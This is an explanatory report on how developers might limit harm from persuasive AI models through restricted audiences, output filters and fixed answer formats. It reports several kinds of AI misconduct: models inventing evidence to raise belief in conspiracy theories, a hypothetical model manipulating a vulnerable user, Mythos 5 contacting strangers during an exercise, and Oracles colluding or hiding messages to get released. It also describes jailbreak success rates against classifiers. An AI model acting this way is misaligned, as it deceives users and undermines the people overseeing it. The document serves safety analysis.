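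People in distress may also seek out chatbots, in which case heavy use and poor mental health would go together even if the chatbots made no difference or helped a little. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) tries to address this problem by surveying Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. Sustained companionship use predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. Two surveys of the same people are better than one, but something else, such as a divorce, could have caused both the companionship use and the lower well-being. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants completed the second survey, so the researchers had to adjust statistically for those who didn't.

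Even if vulnerable people are more likely to seek out chatbots, that doesn't excuse a chatbot that harms them. If someone arrives with a delusion and leaves with a stronger one, the conversation made things worse, even though the person was already ill. We judge doctors and teachers by how they treat the vulnerable people they meet. In the Claude data, signs of actual disempowerment were more common when users were more vulnerable, so the people most likely to seek out a chatbot in a crisis may also be the ones it influences most.

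The GPT-4o update could in principle provide better evidence than any of these cases. OpenAI, not its users, chose the dates, so a sudden change in users' conversations that week would be hard to attribute to the kind of people they were. OpenAI has the data to look for such a change, though five days may be too short to see much.

### What users gain

Most people who return to a chatbot presumably do so because it was useful. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations that found practical guidance, finding information and writing made up over three quarters of use. The same feedback loop that can reinforce a delusion also lets a person fix a boiler by trying one step, reporting what happened and asking for the next.

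Some users also value the company. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises research by Skjuve and colleagues in which many users of Replika, a companion chatbot, described it as a source of friendship and emotional support. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that chatbots can reduce loneliness and may have helped prevent suicides. Much of this evidence is also self-reported and comes from a selected group, since people who disliked a companion have usually stopped using it.

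A model can both help and harm the same person. Liu and colleagues, also summarised in *Irresponsible Counselors*, identified a group of "satisfied dependents" who reported less loneliness and more problematic use. Developers can't assume that taking a model away is harmless. When Replika's owners changed how the chatbot behaved, some people who had become attached to it reported intense feelings of loss.

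## Does limiting who may talk to the model solve the problem?

OpenAI had 500 million weekly users when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, and it can't have known much about most of them. A developer worried about what people will do with a model's answers could let fewer people talk to it.

Suppose the developer admits only a hundred people, all adults whose names and employers it knows. It trains them to check answers and has them sign an agreement that makes them liable for misuse. They do similar jobs, so they make fewer kinds of requests, and staff can read everything they write. If each user sends 50 messages a day and a reviewer needs half a minute per exchange, five or six reviewers can keep up. A million users would need more than 50,000 reviewers. If something goes wrong in the small deployment, the developer can look up who received the answer and call them.

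### How the risk grows with the audience

The earlier calculation for harmful conversations also applies to users. If each of *n* users independently has a chance *p* of causing a serious, unforeseen harm, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. With *p* at one in a million, this is about 0.01% for 100 users, 1% for 10,000 and 63% for a million. A million users cause one harm on average, but some deployments of that size will have two or three, and about 37% will have none.

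With an audience of 100, harm is very unlikely if the one-in-a-million chance applies to each user. But if it applies to each message, 100 people sending 50 messages a day send about 1.8 million in a year, and the chance of at least one harm is 84%.

The formula also gives everyone the same *p*. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a version in which each query has its own probability:

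$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the chance that the model responds to query *i* with the harmful behaviour. A model that usually refuses a question may still answer it if someone asks often enough. Much of the total risk often comes from the few queries with the highest *p*<sub>i</sub>.

If a few users account for most of the risk, vetting could work very well, but the difficulty is knowing who they are. For example, if 100 of a million users each have a 1% chance of causing harm and the rest each have a one in ten million chance, the chance of at least one harm is about 67%. Turning away half the users at random lowers it to 42%. Turning away only the dangerous 100 lowers it to just under 10%, and nearly everyone keeps access to the model.

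Vetting can also raise *p*, because selected users may get a model with fewer safeguards so that they can do work the public version refuses. AISI's testers, for example, ran their July exercise with the cyber classifiers switched off. If removing a safeguard makes harm by each user a hundred times as likely, 10,000 vetted users pose the same risk as a million ordinary ones.

### When everyone talks to the same model

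A million users may have little in common, but they all talk to copies of one model, so a flaw in it affects all of them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new model has an undiscovered habit of giving dangerous advice, which would harm one user in 10,000, and a 99% chance that it is harmless. Each user's overall risk is one in a million. If a million users faced that risk independently, the chance of at least one harm would be 63%. Because they share a model, the chance is about 1%, but if the model does have the flaw, it harms about 100 of them. The average number of harms is one in both cases.

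There is a good argument for starting with few users. Suppose a model has a flaw that harms one in 10,000 users. A trial with 100 users has a 99% chance of harming nobody, but for the same reason, an uneventful trial is little evidence that the model is safe. The developer would need about 30,000 users for a 95% chance of seeing the flaw even once, and with that many users it would cause three harms on average.

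Jones and colleagues try to get round this by forecasting rare failures from small tests. They estimate *p*<sub>i</sub> for each test query, including queries that the model would almost always answer safely, and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*<sub>i</sub>). Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share that exceeds a given score falls roughly in a straight line:

$$\log \Pr(\psi > s) \approx a s + b$$

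The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores and extended the line to queries too rare to appear in the test. In experiments on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions, they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

A factor of ten is a wide margin when the stakes are high. More importantly, the method depends on people asking the same kinds of questions in the trial as after release. A hundred vetted professionals' questions are a poor sample of the public's, so a successful restricted release is weak evidence that a wider one would be safe.

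All these calculations assume that chance determines who receives a harmful answer. A model trying to influence somebody could behave well with 99 users and concentrate on the hundredth, who is lonely or has a password it needs. A model in a chat window can't choose who writes to it, but it can learn a lot about people from their messages. If each attempt on that one person has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 64%, however careful the other 99 users are. A model with internet access can also contact people who aren't its users, as Mythos 5 did when it wrote to strangers on GitHub during an exercise run by AISI staff.

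### A restricted model with uninvited users

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a cybersecurity model that it shared only with selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group of outsiders in a private Discord channel gained access on the day of the announcement.

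One member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg. The group used that person's access and guessed the model's online location from information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks, but had been using it continuously and still had access when Bloomberg reported the story. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

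The restriction still kept the number of users far below that of a public release. It did less for accountability, because Anthropic had not vetted the group as users of the model, and its list of users was wrong from the first day. Anthropic also may not have detected the access quickly, since the group still had it when journalists learned of it.

A list of approved organisations can also hide how many people have access. Suppose 50 organisations each give access to 200 employees and contractors, and each person independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in. The chance that at least one of them does is above 99.99%.

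### Character.AI's age limit

Character.AI, a service where a very large number of users chat with fictional and celebrity characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Several lawsuits had accused the company of endangering children. Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that the company also planned a new system to verify users' ages.

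Teenagers kept access to Character.AI's other features, including videos and streams. The company promoted a format called Stories to them, which *Character.AI launches Stories for teens after banning them from chats* (Roth, 2025) describes as a "structured" choose-your-own-adventure experience. Character.AI therefore restricted the form of the exchange as well as the audience. When Kentucky sued it in January 2026, the company replied that it had gone "much further than the law requires" (WKMS, *Kentucky AG’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth*, 2026).

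Child safety advocates praised Character.AI's ban, but there were already doubts about the age checks the day after the announcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). A year later, the company filed for bankruptcy, and 40 attorneys general wrote to the court about any sale of the business. They objected that the limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the states' notice also objected that the ban covers only users the company correctly identifies as minors and doesn't apply to Stories.

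Keeping minors out of open-ended chats requires identifying a large number of them. According to the notice, the service had more than 21.6 million American accounts by March 2025, of which more than 2.1 million had a declared age under 18. The states think the company had probably also classified many other minors as adults. If one in ten of the service's more than 20 million monthly users was a minor, an age check that caught 90% of the minors would still leave more than 200,000 in the chats.

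Nobody seems to have published a count of how many teenagers stopped chatting. Ryan (2026), in *Character.AI Could Sell Millions of Private Chats*, reports that the New York Attorney General's office recorded 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of testing on accounts registered to children aged 12 to 15, or about one every four and a half minutes. But Ryan gives no date for the tests, so they may predate the ban, and Character.AI disputes the office's account of its safety practices.

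In December 2026, a company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million, subject to the court's approval. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI says the buyer will keep the platform running, is committed to its safety standards, and will not receive the accounts or data of anyone under 18. Excluding minors depends on the same age records that the states distrust, so the account of a 14-year-old recorded as an adult would presumably be transferred too.

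Regulatory pressure may have helped in Australia. In October 2025, eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, sent four AI companion companies formal requests for information about their safety measures. Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users early the next year, and another service, Chub AI, withdrew from the country. Australia's codes are legally enforceable, so a new owner couldn't drop them as it could a voluntary policy. A company that breaches a direction to comply faces penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

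### Rules that leave the audience alone

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It regulates how these chatbots treat minors but does not bar minors from using them. According to JD Supra's *Kentucky Enforcement Action Against Character .AI*, operators must remind minors every three hours that they are talking to an AI and have safeguards against sexually explicit material.

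Few ordinary users will see a reminder that appears every three hours. In the four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day. The reminder is more relevant to people who talk to a companion all evening. It might prompt some of them to go to bed, but it may not make them any harder to influence. In the persuasion experiments, people changed their opinions just as much when they knew they were talking to an AI.

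The attorneys general want any buyer of Character.AI to go further. Their conditions include age checks that don't rely only on a birthdate the user types in, and the removal of characters that claim to be doctors, therapists or lawyers. Removing those characters would also protect adults and any children who get past the age check. Qazinform's *Character.AI data sale faces growing opposition from U.S. states* (2026) mentions chatbot safety laws in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut that are due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

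### Does expertise protect people?

A developer who can't screen out every vulnerable person might admit only experts. Knowledge of the subject seems to help slightly. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less informed ones. But the participants were members of the public, and the figures measure only the AI's lead over humans, so they don't show how well a specialist would resist the AI.

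The best-known case of a chatbot convincing an insider dates from 2022. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, was testing the company's unreleased chatbot LaMDA for discriminatory language when he came to believe that it was sentient. Google rejected his claim and placed him on paid leave in early June. A few days later, *The Washington Post* reported his story and he published a transcript of conversations with the model. Google dismissed him in July.

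Lemoine was a technically trained employee with a duty of confidentiality, and his job was to look for faults in the model. Few users could be more carefully selected, yet talking to the model still changed his beliefs, and people around the world read the conversations. The case is only an anecdote, and it became famous because it was unusual. Lemoine also said that he had reached his conclusion as a priest and not as a scientist, so we can learn little from the case about how well engineers judge a model's answers to engineering questions.

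Expertise probably protects people best where they can check an answer themselves, as Demir did with the suspicious code. A mathematician can work through a model's proof but has no special advantage in judging its advice about a divorce.

Experts can also do more damage when they are wrong. An engineer who works at an electrical substation can act on a false answer about how to operate it, whereas a member of the public has no access to the equipment. Suppose experts are half as likely as other people to act on a bad answer, but cause ten times as much harm when they do. The expected harm per user is then five times as high. A developer who selects users for their skill and seniority should therefore estimate how much harm each could do, as well as how likely each is to make a mistake.

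### Answers that leave the group

A small audience doesn't prevent users from passing answers on. Suppose that everyone who reads an answer passes it to *r* new people on average. If *r* is less than 1, an answer that starts with *n* readers eventually reaches

$$n(1+r+r^2+\dots)=\frac{n}{1-r}$$

If each reader passes an answer on to an average of *r* new people, an answer given to 100 users reaches 200 people in total when *r* is 0.5 and 1,000 when it is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, only the size of the population limits the spread. Allowing fewer users doesn't reduce *r*, and selecting people in important jobs may increase it. An engineer who works on a popular web browser could put a few lines of code from the model on hundreds of millions of computers.

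People who receive an answer second-hand can't talk to the model, so it can't adapt its arguments to their objections, which should make it less persuasive. However, they can't ask it to explain the answer, and they may not know that a model wrote what they are reading.

The developer can see from its records which user received an answer, which is a real advantage over a public release, but not where the answer went next. Users could log everything they pass on, though this would take time. A developer could also forbid them to pass anything on, but a software company that can't put code written by the model into its products has little reason to use the model.

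## Does filtering what the model says solve it?

A developer who can't follow an answer after it leaves the group could use an output filter, which is a program or person that inspects a model's messages and blocks or alters them before the user sees them. Filters work well against some kinds of content, such as instructions for making weapons. They are much less likely to work against harm that comes about through people's beliefs and choices.

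### How a filter decides what to block

The developer starts by describing what the filter should block. Anthropic writes this description as a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of allowing help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, which the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly. Anthropic generates artificial examples from the rules and trains a classifier on them. The classifier scores how likely each new answer is to be forbidden, and the filter blocks any answer that scores above a chosen cut-off.

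Choosing a cut-off is difficult because forbidden answers are rare. Suppose 100 answers in a million are forbidden. A low cut-off might catch 95 of them and wrongly block 3,800 harmless answers, while a higher one might catch 80 and wrongly block 500. With the low cut-off, almost 98% of the blocked answers are harmless. It catches 15 more forbidden answers than the higher cut-off, but blocks 220 more harmless answers for each extra one it catches. That is worthwhile if the forbidden answers are recipes for nerve gas, but not if they are rude jokes.

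More generally, let *p* be the chance that an answer is forbidden, *H* the cost of letting a forbidden answer through, and *C* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If *H* is nine times *C*, the developer should block answers that have more than a 10% chance of being forbidden. If *H* is a million times *C*, the cut-off falls to about one in a million, and the filter will block nearly everything on the subject.

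Anthropic made roughly this choice with its Fable 5 model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch because misuse could be catastrophic, and sent them to a less capable model instead. Its general policy, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* calls a "safety margin," is to set its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless.

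### How well Anthropic's filters work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of these filters. They cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

The next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), needs much less computation. It scores each answer together with the question, since an answer can look innocent on its own. A simple classifier called a probe first scores every exchange, using numbers the model already computed while writing. It sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier and lets the rest through. The probe doesn't block anything by itself, so its false alarms use extra computing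 time but don't annoy users.

To compare designs, Anthropic had testers try to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack worked on more than five questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Design | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
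|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The final design is clearly cheaper, adding only about 1% to the cost of running a large model. The other improvements are less certain. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the researchers' own version of the earlier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the new design explains little of that drop. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final design in about 198,000 attempts. At the earlier design's rate, they would have been expected to find three or four, but there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

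No tester found an attack on the final design that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the paid programme did find such attacks on the two-stage version without the probe. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A filter of this kind makes misuse slower and harder, which helps a great deal when few people have the skill and patience to get past it.

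### Limits that theorists have proved

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, for some models no efficient outside filter can tell harmful prompts or answers from harmless ones. One assumption is that some puzzles take at least a certain amount of computing time to solve, whatever method is used. Cryptographers widely believe this but haven't proved it.

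Even if the assumptions are true, the proofs show only that such models can exist, not that any company has built one. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their main proof may behave in contrived ways, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before, as when thieves stole more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum in 2016. The proofs also cover only filters without access to the model's internal workings. Anthropic's probe has that access, so the proofs don't rule out that it could work, but they don't show that it will.

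### When the harm depends on the reader

The tests of Anthropic's filters deal with dangerous technical information, where most of the harm is in the text. A grader can compare an answer with a list of the details a weapon-maker would need, but nobody can write a similar list for a conversation that ends a marriage. Anthropic's choice of filters fits this pattern. The company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* names four types of classifier, covering cybersecurity, biology, the development of advanced language models, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). None covers persuasion, although Anthropic may deal with manipulation in other ways, such as through training.

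Suppose a chatbot tells a user that he has put up with enough and should stop answering his brother's calls. This is sensible advice if the brother is harassing him, but it could be disastrous if the user is in a paranoid episode and the brother is trying to get him to a doctor. A filter that reads only the answer has to treat both cases the same way. If one in 1,000 people who receive this answer is in the second situation, the filter must either let the advice reach that person or withhold good advice from the other 999.

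Having the filter read the whole conversation helps if the user has revealed enough. But a person with a delusion describes it as fact, so the filter's evidence comes from the person most mistaken about the situation. A developer could also give the filter medical records or messages from the user's family, but few users would accept that.

### Harmless messages in a harmful sequence

In the conversations where Claude managed people's love lives over 50 to 100 exchanges, almost any single draft message would have been the sort of help people ask for every day. The problem was that the user had stopped making decisions. If a filter blocks any message that would shift someone's opinion by more than five points, ten messages worth three points each can still shift it by 30. Lowering the cut-off below three points would block those messages, but it would also block many ordinary explanations.

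Classifiers that score the whole conversation are better suited to this, and a developer could train one to detect escalation or growing dependence. They would still miss a pattern spread over several conversations unless someone kept records linking those conversations. A developer who had removed the model's memory to close the deployment would then have to add memory to the filter.

### A reviewer is also a reader

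People could judge the borderline cases, but reviewing even 5.5% of ten million daily exchanges, at half a minute each, would take more than 570 full-time reviewers.

These reviewers would spend their days reading the messages most likely to mislead somebody. They would have some protection, because the model didn't write the messages for them and can't answer their objections. But half a minute is too short to check a dozen factual claims, and looking for faults in LaMDA didn't protect Blake Lemoine. A second model could review the messages without exposing more people, but in the newsroom shop the AI chief executive fell for the same forged minutes as the AI shopkeeper.

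### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Even a filter that could measure influence perfectly might block influence that is good for people. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) describes experiments in which people who believed a conspiracy theory explained it and gave their evidence, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against it over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

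*Science*, which published the study, later issued an expression of concern. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had left stray rows in the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, and the finding seems to have survived the errors. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people, and the reduction is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

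Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* reports that talking to Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially reduced belief in a trial with 1,224 believers. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested the method on theories about very recent events, when little evidence had been published. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that the two experiments were run after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, and that the chatbot could counter such theories while they were still emerging.

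*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and was randomly assigned to a model that argued either for it or against it. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version, with its safeguards in place, raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9.

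One participant began 49% confident that the government was using aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. After talking to the ordinary GPT-4o, which made up evidence, the participant was 99% confident. The researchers then had the model correct its false claims, and confidence fell to 10%. This case was extreme, but average belief also rose after the conversation and fell after the correction. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by an average of 19.2 points and left people more sceptical than at the start.

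The ordinary model's misleading and corrective conversations had nearly the same amount of influence on people, so even a perfect measure of influence would barely distinguish them. A filter that blocked both would protect people from the misleading conversations but deprive them of the corrective ones. It would also block the corrections that undid the damage. To keep the benefit, the filter has to separate conversations by whether their conclusions are true and by the purpose of their arguments.

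A filter also could not easily single out the people at risk. The estimated gap between the two treatments was 17.5 points for the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 for the most persuadable. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade. Age, religiosity and political identification had no reliable connection to how easily people were persuaded, so a typical user profile would help little.

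The results for sharing are more encouraging. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. When the model argued against a theory, the proportion who said they would probably share a post supporting it fell by about 24 percentage points. When the model argued for it, that proportion rose by less than nine points with each of the four models tested, and the increases weren't statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, although nobody in the experiment posted anything.

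### How far does requiring the truth help?

In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues added a short instruction to GPT-4o's prompt to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The model then raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued for a conspiracy theory, compared with 11.9 without the instruction. When it argued against one, it lowered belief by 11.0 points, which was not significantly different from before.

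Part of the improvement came from the model failing to argue for the theory, which happened in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Often it began by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect, mostly by using true statements in a misleading way. For example, the US Public Health Service did withhold treatment from Black men with syphilis for decades to study the disease. A fact-checker would pass that statement in a history lesson, where it informs people, and also in a conversation about aircraft trails, where it can make a false theory sound more likely.

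The experiment used an instruction to the model, but its figures also suggest how a fact-checking filter might perform. Without the instruction, GPT-4o made about 13 checkable claims per conversation, of which about 23% were false when it argued for a theory and 4.5% when it argued against. If the false claims were scattered at random, a filter that blocked every conversation containing at least one would stop 96% of the misleading conversations and 44% of the corrective ones. With the truth instruction, it would stop about 52% and 39%. Such a filter is good at catching a model that makes many false claims, but it hardly distinguishes a model that misleads with facts from one that makes occasional errors.

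The fourth experiment gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. The results when the researchers told them to promote a theory were:

| Model | Conversations in which it did so | Change in belief | Claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

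Claude raised belief the most, though its share of false claims was less than half of Gemini's. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result agrees with the earlier finding that false claims don't make a model more persuasive. A filter that counted false claims would have ranked the harm from these three models in the wrong order.

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory, and sometimes refused. So a developer can build a model that resists instructions to mislead, which seems more promising than trying to catch misleading answers afterwards. Such a model may be less helpful to people with a good reason to want a one-sided case, such as a student preparing for a debate or a novelist writing a crank's speech. The experiment didn't test whether GPT-5.2 would help them.

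A rule about truth also does little to filter advice that contains few factual claims. If the flattering version of GPT-4o told someone that leaving their job was brave, a fact-checker would have had no factual claim to check.

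## Does a fixed answer format solve it?

Filtering is hard because it has to work on text that nobody has seen before. A developer can avoid that problem by limiting the model's answers to a fixed format, such as yes or no, a choice from a menu, a number, or a proof that a program has checked. If the list of permitted answers is short, a person can read all of them before the system is released.

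### Counting the bits

A model that picks one of *m* permitted answers conveys at most log<sub>2</sub> *m* bits of information, so a yes or no carries at most 1 bit and a choice from a list of 1,024 carries at most 10. Over a conversation, these limits add up while the number of possible answer sequences multiplies, so twenty yes-or-no answers carry at most 20 bits in total but can come in 1,048,576 different sequences.

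The information in ordinary English is harder to measure, because readers can guess much of the text. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon had a person guess passages from a book one character at a time, trying each character until they got it right. When the person knew the previous 100 characters, the first guess was right 80% of the time. A character conveys little information if the reader could have guessed it, and Shannon calculated that characters carry between 0.6 and 1.3 bits each on average.

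In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's replies averaged 294 words. That is about 1,600 characters, since an average English word has 4.5 letters and is followed by a space.

| Answer | Bits | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 2 |
| Choice from a list of 1,024 | 10 | 1,024 |
| Twenty yes-or-no answers | 20 | about 1 million |
| 55-word reply | 180 to 390 | at least 10<sup>54</sup> |
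| 294-word reply | 970 to 2,100 | at least 10<sup>292</sup> |

The figures for text are rough. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated Shannon's guessing game with language models in place of people. Their results fell within his limits at 100 characters of context, but on web text the models' guesses kept improving slightly with up to about 10,000 characters. A long reply may therefore carry somewhat less information than Shannon's figures suggest. However, these figures are averages for normal prose, and a model hiding a message could write strange text that carries more. With 26 letters and a space, 294 words can hold about 7,700 bits.

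Shortening replies doesn't turn free text into a list that someone can vet, because nobody can vet 10<sup>54</sup> answers either. It also reduces the model's influence less than the drop in bits would suggest. A 55-word reply has less than a fifth of the bits of a 294-word one, but the slowed AI that wrote such short replies still changed minds as effectively as coached debaters did.

### Why one bit can be enough

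Suppose a developer is worried about a particular harm, and let *h*(*l*) be the chance that it happens after people read answer *l*. Now imagine secretly replacing the model with a random draw from the same list *L* of *m* answers. The chance of harm becomes the average of *h* over the list, written *h̄*. No chance can be negative, so the worst single answer can't exceed the sum of them all:

$$\max_{l \in L} h(l)\ \le\ \sum_{l \in L} h(l)\ =\ m\,\bar h$$

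So even a model that chose its answers to cause the harm, and predicted its readers' reactions perfectly, could make the harm at most *m* times as likely as random answers would. For a single yes-or-no answer, the limit is twice as likely.

How much harm a malicious model can do with a one-bit answer depends on the question. Suppose a museum asks a model whether to open on Mondays, and deciding by coin toss would lead to a fatal accident one time in ten million. A malicious model could raise that chance to two in ten million at most. Now suppose a dam operator asks whether to open the floodgates, and one of the two answers would drown a town. A coin toss would drown the town half the time, and a malicious model could do it every time.

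The number of bits therefore limits how precisely a model can steer people, but not how large the consequences of one answer can be. Bringing about one outcome out of a million equally likely ones takes about 20 bits, while bringing about the worse of two takes one, however bad that outcome is.

Before relying on a fixed format, a developer can therefore ask what would happen if people received random answers and trusted them. A short menu firmly limits the harm if the result would be a few badly chosen fonts, but it gives almost no protection if the result would be a flooded town. The test becomes less reassuring as answers accumulate. Over twenty yes-or-no answers, the factor *m* is more than a million, so an accident with a one-in-a-million chance under random answers could become certain.

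An answer can also have large effects that nobody intended. AlphaGo had at most 363 options each turn, or about 8.5 bits, and it still changed how professionals play.

### A short list of permitted answers

Researchers worked on fixed formats well before today's chatbots, usually by imagining an Oracle, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) designed two Oracles meant to be safe under very pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that an Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it cares only about its reward, which is highest if it escapes, and that at least one of its possible answers would lead somebody to release it. Without further restrictions, such an Oracle would find that answer and give it.

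The low-bandwidth Oracle may only choose from a short list of permitted answers, and the developer leaves out any answer that could lead to the Oracle's release. If the list is still too long to inspect, the developer can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. That estimate is a guess about human psychology, and Armstrong and O'Rourke don't explain how to make it.

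The developer also has to reward each answer separately, so that the Oracle maximizes only its reward for the current question. If it maximized its total reward over many questions, it could give a series of individually harmless answers that together led to its release.

For example, an investor might ask which company's shares will do best next week. The list *L* contains the companies' names. A week later, the developer ranks the companies by how their shares performed and rewards the Oracle according to the rank *r*(*o*) of the one it named:

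$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1}$$

The best company earns a reward of 1 and the worst earns 0. In a list of 26, naming the second best earns 0.96.

Because people read the answer, it may influence which company does best. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving". Writing ∅ for a blank answer, they require that

$$\arg\max_{o' \in L}\ \mathbb{E}\big(R(o') \mid o = \varnothing\big) = \arg\max_{o' \in L}\ \mathbb{E}\big(R(o')\big)$$

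The answer that would have been best if the Oracle had stayed silent must still be best when people hear it. Suppose that without an answer, company A's shares would rise by 5%, B's by 4% and C's by 1%. If being named adds half a percentage point, A remains the right answer, because naming B would lift it only to 4.5%. If being named adds three points, naming B would lift it to 7%, above A's 5%, so the Oracle would be right if it named either A or B. If being named adds ten points, the Oracle would be right about any of the three, and the investor would learn nothing about the companies from its choice.

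Some useful questions have no answer that anyone can check later. If the Oracle recommends a research project and a foundation funds it, nobody knows how the rejected projects would have turned out. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project chosen at random, and rewarding the Oracle for how much better its choice does than the random one. This could be a fair test, but the foundation has to pay for a second project each time.

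### Two safe answers can make a dangerous one

A developer who trusts only very short messages may try to combine several into a longer answer. Suppose the developer is confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but has a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. Two Oracles could each supply half of the answer. The developer has vetted the 32 messages that each Oracle can send, but nobody has vetted the 1,024 possible combinations. For example, naming one household chemical is harmless, but a reader who is given the names of two may mix them and produce a poisonous gas.

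Armstrong and O'Rourke allow the arrangement if the developer can check the first half, reward the first Oracle and shut it down before starting the second. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, both Oracles may do better by cooperating on a message that gets them released. The same problem arises when one person asks one model many questions, as people normally do with a chatbot.

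*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* discusses an Oracle that can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". This limit would greatly slow social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring a person into granting access or taking an action. Allowing the Oracle to give probabilities to three significant figures would raise the information in each answer from about 1.6 bits to about 10, though users would need fewer follow-up questions. With either format, the Oracle could still influence human affairs through what its answers recommend.

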